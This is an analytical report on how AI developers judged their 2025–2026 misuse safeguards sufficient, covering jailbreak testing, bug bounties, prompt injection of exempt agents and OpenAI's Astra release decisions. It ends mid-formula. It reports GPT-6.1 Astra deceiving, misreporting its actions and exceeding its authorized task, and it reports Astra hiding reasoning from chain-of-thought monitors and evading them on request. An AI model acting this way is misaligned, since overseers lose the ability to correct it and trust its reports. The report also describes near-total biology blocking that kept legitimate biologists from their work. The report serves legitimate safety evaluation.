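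Anthropic later "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, one of its safeguards from 2025, because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority. This somewhat weakens the original argument, in which offline monitoring was one way to discover jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed.

Anthropic also sounded slightly less sure about some of the other routes. It had previously said that an attacker was unlikely to find a private jailbreak. It now called this "plausible", though it stressed that extensive testing had found few jailbreaks. It still considered abuse of an exemption unlikely, but "not implausible", and it said that stealing the weights would be very challenging for "the majority" of attackers, where it had earlier said the vast majority. These changes are small, and some may not have been deliberate. Anthropic also added an eighth variant but redacted its description.

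Anthropic's conclusion also became more ambitious. In 2025 it claimed to have put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to catastrophic harm. In 2026 it claimed to have made a strong enough case that using its products or stealing its model weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause such harm. It rated the contribution of its models to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Fewer jailbreaks than expected support a more favourable conclusion, but most of the evidence is still about jailbreaks rather than the harm that the new claim concerns.

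### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic's second Risk Report disclosed a failure that neither of the earlier reports had addressed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

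A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages, so none reached a reviewer. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker, and Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have been hired.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message the users had sent. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

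Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning depends on the 2025 assumption that an attacker needs sustained help. It also assumes that Sonnet flagged the conversations that mattered, because staff read only 92 transcripts.

In a footnote to the 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it would regard a period in which its output classifiers were down, and harmful questions got answers, as somewhat worse than a period in which universal jailbreaks were available. It expected such outages to be rare. For the contractors, the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. The estimate of one day in 5 to 10 concerned jailbreaks available to the public, so the contractors' case does not refute it, but does show that it left out an important way for the safeguards to fail.

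The reassessment triggers did not catch the problem either, although Anthropic had promised to watch for differences between products. The tests it described in February sent identical prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in the February report.

Anthropic therefore corrected its February verdict from very low to low. It added that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and outsiders can probably learn more about the reliability of these verdicts from it than from the original ratings.

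The August report also considers a newer route to misuse, in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent that is exempt from the classifiers by planting instructions in something it reads online (prompt injection). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, summarizes why Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely. Criminals already have a financial incentive to hijack agents for free computing, and no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that large-scale hijacking is hard, but weaker evidence that a single attacker would find it hard to hijack one agent for a short time.

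### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. CB-1 is close to the threshold Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 and involves the same kind of inexpert attacker. According to *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's unofficial digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, CB-1 covers weapons that others have already developed and that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, and attackers with more resources, such as a team backed by experts.

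For models at CB-1, Anthropic uses the safeguards it developed for Opus 4: real-time classifiers, vetting of exempt users, a bug bounty, searches for jailbreaks and protection of the weights. In February 2026, the only safeguard it listed for CB-2 was continued monitoring of capabilities, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. It said it might add classifiers later.

The distinction became harder to maintain in June with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights, but Fable has broader blocking classifiers and Mythos is available by invitation only. In their system card, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

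The 2025 safeguards were poorly suited to expert attackers. Anthropic had designed them to block a narrow range of information that a novice would need, whereas an expert's dangerous questions can look like ordinary research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. These restrictions were much stronger than its CB-1 safeguards, and Anthropic applied them before it had concluded that the model was at CB-2. This was cautious, but it prevented many legitimate biologists from using the model for their work.

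Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, in the August Risk Report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but found that they did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the models would seem to have crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about ignoring the other ways a model could help.

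MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a later model, points out that Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human participants. Such tests, like Anthropic's earlier laboratory trial, are slow to repeat for each new model.

Evidence from actual use is still limited. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Their stronger restrictions may explain this, but the models had also been available for only a short time, in some cases to very few people.

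Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 covers the matter briefly. Anthropic held its judgement about novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and deployed the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

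## Sufficiency verdicts in the system cards of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic made the case for its ASL-3 safeguards in a separate report, while OpenAI gives its verdicts mainly in system cards. OpenAI's verdicts since mid-2025 begin with precautionary ratings and continue to Astra, its first model at the Critical level.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened safeguards and expanded its tests in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for the user, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August.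 In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

In each case OpenAI decided to "treat" the model as High, applying the High safeguards without first establishing that the model needed them. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it makes the safeguards hard to judge by their results. If nothing goes wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been able to do much harm.

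In September 2026, OpenAI still described Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests of laboratory skills, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. It added that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

The High category also covers a wide range of models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex were both High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It made these changes under the same April 2025 framework, so two verdicts at the High level may describe quite different safeguards.

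OpenAI can also base a verdict on safeguards from an earlier launch. On September 22 it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card and treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology. It said it had therefore given them the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI's framework provides for this kind of reuse, which is reasonable if the new models are about as dangerous as the old ones. The shared High label doesn't establish that they are, because one model can be just above the High threshold and another just below Critical.

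### The decision on Astra

OpenAI reached its decision on Astra over about four weeks in August and early September 2026, after a pause that followed the Hugging Face breach in July:

- **August 7:** OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
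- **August 18:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a continuing hold on the company's largest planned run.
- **August 28:** OpenAI restarted that run.
- **September 1:** OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **September 3:** OpenAI began the release and published the system card.

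The announcement of August 7 was a provisional finding, and OpenAI went on to collect more evidence.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this result somewhat because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

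The most direct evidence came from tests on real products, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it did so in another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

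OpenAI could have argued that this was not enough for a Critical designation, which brings more demanding requirements. A model can meet the threshold by developing attacks of every severity against "many" hardened critical systems without human help, but the card describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A model can also meet the threshold by devising and executing new kinds of attack from a general instruction, and OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met.

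OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology. It used four tests of biological design and included results from a helpful-only version because Astra refuses some of these requests.

| Test of biological design | Astra's best reported score | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
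| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests, in most cases by a wide margin. But three of the tests were new, and OpenAI, which based their warning levels partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, called those levels preliminary and hard to set. The result mattered because a Critical rating in biology would have required a standard for biological safeguards that OpenAI had not written.

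### The wording of the Astra verdict

On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the test in its framework. Two days later, OpenAI wrote in the system card that its leadership had determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". It added that the internal Safeguards Report also informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

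The group appears to have recommended release. OpenAI did not quote the recommendation or disclose any disagreement within the group, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was close.

Both statements are also about release, although OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model too. OpenAI described many of its protections for internal work on Astra, including encrypting the model and testing it before wider use by employees, but neither sufficiency verdict covers them. This omission matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, which shows that a model can be dangerous before release.

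OpenAI calls the safeguards section of the card a public summary of the internal report and explains that the full report contains details that could help attackers. The framework's four requirements for a Safeguards Report are a convenient way to check how much the summary includes:

- **Routes to harm:** The summary identifies two main routes in cybersecurity, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. It also gives three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. It does not match each scenario to particular safeguards.
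- **Effectiveness:** This is the fullest part, with results for refusals, monitors and red-teaming.
- **Residual risk:** The summary has no separate assessment of the risk that remains, although OpenAI had promised on September 1 to be transparent about it.
- **Limitations:** OpenAI mentions these in various places. For example, it warns that harmful actions can occur before its monitor intervenes.

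The most important omission is an assessment of residual risk, because that risk is what the verdict is about. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor, but not whether it thinks the remaining chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a million. OpenAI may have no reliable way to calculate such a number, but it could have described the remaining risk in words, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

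### The reasons for the verdict

OpenAI's argument for biology resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. It intends refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". OpenAI tested its safeguards against three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It shared the scenarios with selected outsiders but did not publish them.

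Friction is less useful in cybersecurity because an attacker who gets one working attack on a widely used system may be able to reuse it against thousands of targets without further help from the model. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since it requires Astra's safeguards to robustly prevent such attacks, and its threat model includes users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. OpenAI therefore gives the same verdict, "sufficient", to a biology argument that allows for occasional safeguard failures and a cybersecurity argument that allows for far fewer.

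Much of OpenAI's public case for Astra's safety consists of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, lists seven important facts about the launch. Four are ways in which Astra is safer than Sol, such as resisting jailbreaks or staying within its instructions.

These improvements are relevant, but they don't show that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI had judged Sol to be a High model, while Astra is Critical and can do more damage when a safeguard fails. If Astra's safeguards failed half as often as Sol's but each failure caused four times as much expected harm, the overall risk would double. To show sufficiency, OpenAI would need some estimate of the harm from each failure, which the public summary does not provide.

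The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI was still confident in releasing Astra because the model respected safety restrictions more reliably than Sol in other tests. It added that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it did not publish, unless it had new ways of showing that its models behave well.

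On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in all settings. The correction makes the card more accurate but weakens one of the main reasons for the verdict.

### Which standard OpenAI applied

In its September 1 verdict, OpenAI cited its framework and linked to the April 2025 version, which required a halt until the company had specified a standard for Critical models. This has at least two possible explanations.

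OpenAI's framework has a general test for both High and Critical models, which requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may have applied that test here, but the test already existed when the company wrote the instruction to halt. If passing it were enough for a Critical model, the instruction would have had no purpose.

The requirements in the September 1 post more plausibly supplied the missing standard for cybersecurity. But OpenAI published them in the same post as its finding that Astra met them, two days before the release, so outsiders could not criticize the standard before OpenAI applied it.

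It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own procedure for changing the framework, which requires the Safety Advisory Group to review proposed changes and make a recommendation. The September 1 post does not mention such a review or describe its requirements as an amendment to the framework.

OpenAI had been more specific about its rules for development than about those for release. On August 18, it said that it required monitoring of all work in which Astra used tools. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. An outside auditor could check whether staff followed the 30-minute rule, but would find it much harder to check whether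 safeguards "robustly prevent" an attack, as OpenAI requires for release.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the instruction took effect. If it took effect only when OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, it never required a halt, because the designation and the new requirements appeared in the same post. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days before that post. This interpretation makes the instruction almost meaningless, since a company could always write the standard before designating the model.

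If the instruction instead took effect on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company complied only in part, because it stopped only some of the work on Astra. The two-week training pause is weak evidence of compliance, because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face breach. But Axios reported that OpenAI did not want its new safety measures to be seen as simply a reaction to the breach.

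OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the partial halt. It used the smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards, which it could not have done with all work stopped. The delays were also costly. These are good reasons for a rule that allows limited safety work during a halt, but the 2025 framework has no such exception. OpenAI could have added one when it became clear that Astra was close to the threshold.

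AI Lab Watch complained that the standards for the High level were vague. The framework at least gives examples of acceptable safeguards and tests for that level, but it gives none for the Critical level, so the verdict on Astra depended even more on OpenAI's judgement.

OpenAI has since introduced another cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* news page dates to November 5, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI set out its safeguards in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. In Astra's case, the company declared the safeguards sufficient for release but gave no verdict for the earlier stages. A separate verdict for each stage would fix that omission.

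### The model OpenAI did not release

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra. The company had planned to launch the new model in October and add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined than the earlier model to give up on hard tasks. But it also behaved more deceptively, sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back for instructions.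 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done.

The two problems could be related, because a model that keeps going when a task becomes difficult may also be more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask. Jain acknowledged that safety and alignment involve trade-offs, but did not say that persistence had caused the failures.

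The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's assessments can come out negative, because the company gave up a planned product shortly before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially valuable.

It is weaker evidence about the framework, because the reported reasons concern how the model behaved towards its users, and none of the three reports mentions a finding that safeguards failed to minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may have applied a product standard that is stricter than the framework in some respects. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents had entered systems without permission in several incidents, so the same test results might have led to a different decision a year earlier.

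In both Astra decisions, OpenAI compared the new model with an earlier one. It defended GPT-6 Astra largely by showing that the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra after finding more deception than in the earlier model. OpenAI may in practice require each model to be at least as well behaved as the last, though two cases are too few to be sure. That would be a useful minimum, but it would not show whether the previous model was safe enough.

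Negative decisions are also harder for outsiders to study. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments, which does not clearly require it to publish anything about a model it decides not to deploy. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from press reports and a few remarks by Jain. A detailed account of a failed assessment would reveal more about OpenAI's threshold than another account of a successful one.

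### What Google, Meta and xAI must decide

Verdicts take a different form under the 2025 frameworks of the other three developers. Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case only once a model reaches a critical capability level. If Google concludes that a model is below that level, it may not need to formally judge the safeguards. A Google verdict may therefore be about either the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

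Under Meta's framework, safeguards can lower a model's rating from High to Moderate. A Moderate rating could therefore mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that it was dangerous but has good safeguards. A jailbreak discovered later would do little harm in the first case but could do a great deal in the second. Readers could tell the cases apart only if Meta reported the model's risk both with and without safeguards.

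xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions makes for the simplest verdict. However, it covers only biological and chemical weapons, so a passing score is no evidence about cyberattacks or unauthorized actions by the model. A model as strong in cybersecurity as Astra could pass it easily. The limit also concerns how often a model answers questions, while the harm that follows depends on who is asking and what they can do with the answers.

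### The verdicts compared

The rows for Google, Meta and xAI show what their frameworks require, while the OpenAI rows show decisions on particular models.

| Developer | Document | Stated risk level | Form of the verdict | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (2025) | High in biology | Treated as High, with matching safeguards | Precaution, without definitive evidence of the ability |
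| OpenAI | System card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High in cybersecurity | Treated as High, with matching safeguards | Precaution |
| OpenAI | System card for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | High in cybersecurity | Released with High safeguards | Stronger classifiers and automated red-teaming |
| OpenAI | September 1 post and system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and are "sufficient" for launch | Summary of the internal report: threat models, refusal and monitoring tests, red-teaming |
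| OpenAI | Appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | High in cybersecurity and biology | Same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models | Capability assessment and reference to the earlier card |
| OpenAI | Statements to the press on GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | None reported | Not released | Problems with deception and staying within authorization |
| Google | *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Critical capability level | Internal body must find the safety case adequate | Safety case |
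| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | High | Safeguards must reduce the risk to Moderate | Assessment of how much the model still helps an attacker |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework* (2025) | No level; a limit for biological and chemical weapons | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Share of restricted questions answered |

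## How resistance to misuse is measured

Most of the evidence behind these verdicts comes from tests in which people or programs attack the safeguards. Developers report the results in different units, such as the share of attacks blocked, the share of tasks an attacker completed, or the hours an expert spent. Some tests target the model alone, and others target the whole product with its classifiers running. Two similar percentages can therefore describe very different levels of protection.

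### Block rates and false alarms

Testers measure a block rate by assembling a fixed set of harmful requests, often with known jailbreaks applied, and counting the share that the safeguards stop. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, so it is good for checking that a new model is no worse than the last one. But the attacks do not change in response to the safeguards, and the result depends heavily on who chose them.

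One example of a block rate is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, so the figure probably describes the model alone, although it does not say whether any classifiers were running.

Astra's system card also includes fixed sets of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which OpenAI ran on the model alone. Attacker models wrote these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI warns that low scores for those models are expected. This also makes Astra look better in the comparison, since it may resist nearly all of these prompts and still be easy to jailbreak with new ones.

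OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose attacks it had not used in training. Astra's high scores are therefore evidence that it did more than memorize its training attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it would resist attackers who study it.

A block rate also leaves out how much help the user got before the block. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (over 99%) at ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks. On average, the flag came after 27 turns.

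A safeguard that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate, so developers also need to measure false positives, the harmless requests that the safeguard stops. *Constitutional Classifiers++* adjusts most of the classifiers it compares so that each refuses 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. It also reports that the final system, run in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original research system. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the share of queries wrongly refused can't be higher.

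An average over all traffic is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected, because most users never ask about viruses or software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company stopped blocking users from searching source code for flaws, which is a normal part of writing secure software. Anthropic kept the block on searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

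System cards usually also report how models respond to plainly harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Mythos 5, tested without classifiers, responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, the same model with classifiers, scored 96.94%, which is within the margin of error. The classifiers made no visible difference because they don't address most of the 16 policy areas the test covers. A high score on this test is reassuring about everyday use but is almost no evidence of how well a model resists determined attackers.

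### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try again after a refusal. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that the defence holds against all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 99.7% of one test set, which corresponds to a success rate per attempt of p = 0.003. At that rate, the probability that the defence holds is 0.74 against 100 attempts, 0.22 against 500, and 0.05 against 1,000. A defence with a high average block rate can therefore still be almost certain to fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

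The same calculation shows how much Astra and Sol differ. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, a model would withstand ten attempts 41% of the time, compared with 0.5% at a rate of 59%. Despite this large improvement, a model at 91.5% would withstand 50 attempts only about 1% of the time, so OpenAI needs its other layers of protection.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating the same idea will do worse. A developer may also ban an account long before its 500th attempt. The 0.3% average can be even more misleading if a few attacks work every time and the rest never do, because an attacker who finds one that works will succeed on every later request.

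OpenAI's multi-turn test accounts for repeated attempts. Automated attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if none of them gets unsafe help. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, again without classifiers, and that the attackers were quite different from those used in training. Results by budget are more useful than an average because a reader can look up the result for the number of attempts a real attacker might make.

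Anthropic ran an adaptive test on the whole system. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short cyber task, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. With each target model's normal safeguards on, the attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. It describes the success rate in a similar test of Opus 5 as very low and comparable to Fable 5's.

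Comparing Fable 5's 5% with the 8.5% of cyber jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse doesn't show which product is safer, because the tests differed. Anthropic's attacker had up to 400 turns for each task, which makes its test harder to pass. But Fable 5 was tested with its classifiers, while Astra was probably tested without any.

### What a record of no failures shows

When testers find no successful attack, the success rate could still be above zero, but the number of attempts limits how high it could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three".

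In the private bug bounty for Fable 5, participants made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, but 2,000 attempts are too few to show it.

For Opus 5, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times on each task, and it never succeeded. This puts an upper bound of 2% on the success rate per attempt for any one task. At that rate, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Combining the tasks would reduce the upper bound, but only for the average success rate across tasks, and one task could still be much easier to attack than the rest.

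These bounds also apply only to attackers like those in the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions. That was easier than getting it to complete a whole task, but it shows how much the result depends on the testers and their goals.

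Small numbers of successful attacks also make comparisons between systems unreliable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. The paper reports that the new system was the most robust of those it evaluated. But if the new system were as vulnerable as the old one, red-teamers would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably better, but this count alone is not strong evidence of that.

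### Hours of expert work

If an attacker needs months of help, the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is more relevant than the success rate of a single prompt. Anthropic has measured this time for several generations of the classifiers it uses to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Against the previous generation, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions, and they reported taking an average of 27 hours. Against a replacement that uses more compute, they found one, which took 100 hours.

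Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in a version of that replacement that costs less to run. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the bounty results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

No universal jailbreak of the final system was found in over 1,700 hours, but this result holds only if a universal jailbreak must get answers to all eight questions. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of them. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, would probably meet that definition.

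The total also combines the work of many people. A hundred testers who spend 17 hours each could all miss a jailbreak that takes one person 30 hours to develop. It would therefore help if developers also reported the longest individual efforts.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing if the chance of a discovery stays constant over time. By June 5, 2026, a public bounty on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal one. The rule therefore gives an upper bound of three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach 333 hours in about four days.

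Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is closer to a pass mark than most of what developers publish. The bounty result is consistent with this standard but doesn't establish that Fable 5 meets it, because the public participants were not necessarily top experts.

### Loss of answer quality

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still leave the attacker with poor answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this effect by testing Claude Opus 4 under two jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

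A jailbroken model's loss of ability could make a successful attack much less dangerous, but relying on this is risky because the loss differed greatly between the two jailbreaks. The researchers expect that attackers could develop new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

In Anthropic's bounties, a language model lists the details that a good answer should contain. A jailbroken answer counts as harmful only if it includes at least half as many of these details as an undefended model's answer, so a jailbreak that got 40% as many on every question would not count as a success.

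Anthropic now rates jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category for Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is more useful than a count of jailbreaks, though it leaves more to Anthropic's judgement.

### The results side by side

| Model | Test | What the testers attacked | Result |
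|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | Probably the model alone | Refused 91.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adaptive multi-turn attackers, by budget | Model alone | Better than earlier models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human red-teaming on weapons questions | Model with classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Automated attacker, up to 400 turns | Whole system | Attacker completed 5% of cyber tasks |
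| Claude Fable 5 | Private bug bounty | Whole system | No successes in 2,000 submissions |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public bug bounty | Whole system, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated attacker, up to 400 calls | Whole system, earlier snapshot of the model | "Very low" success rate |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's automated attacker | Whole system, earlier snapshot of the model | No successes in 150 attempts per task |
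| Claude Opus 5 | Plainly harmful requests | Model alone | Harmless response to 96.34% |

### From test results to an estimate of risk

If a test shows that an expert needs 50 hours to bypass a developer's safeguards, the developer still has to decide whether that is enough. A safety case is one way to connect the test result to that decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that argue a model lacks a dangerous ability from those that argue mitigations will prevent misuse.

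*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument about a hypothetical developer's safeguards. It follows UK AISI's five-step principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, which go from defining what the safeguards must prevent, through describing and testing them, to making a safety case. The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

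A red team tries to get answers to a set of requests that represents the whole misuse project. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how much time the tester spends evading the safeguards. Real account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer only tells testers when they would have been banned. For each of these bans, it adds the time needed to get around a ban, which a separate team measures, to the tester's total.

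The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

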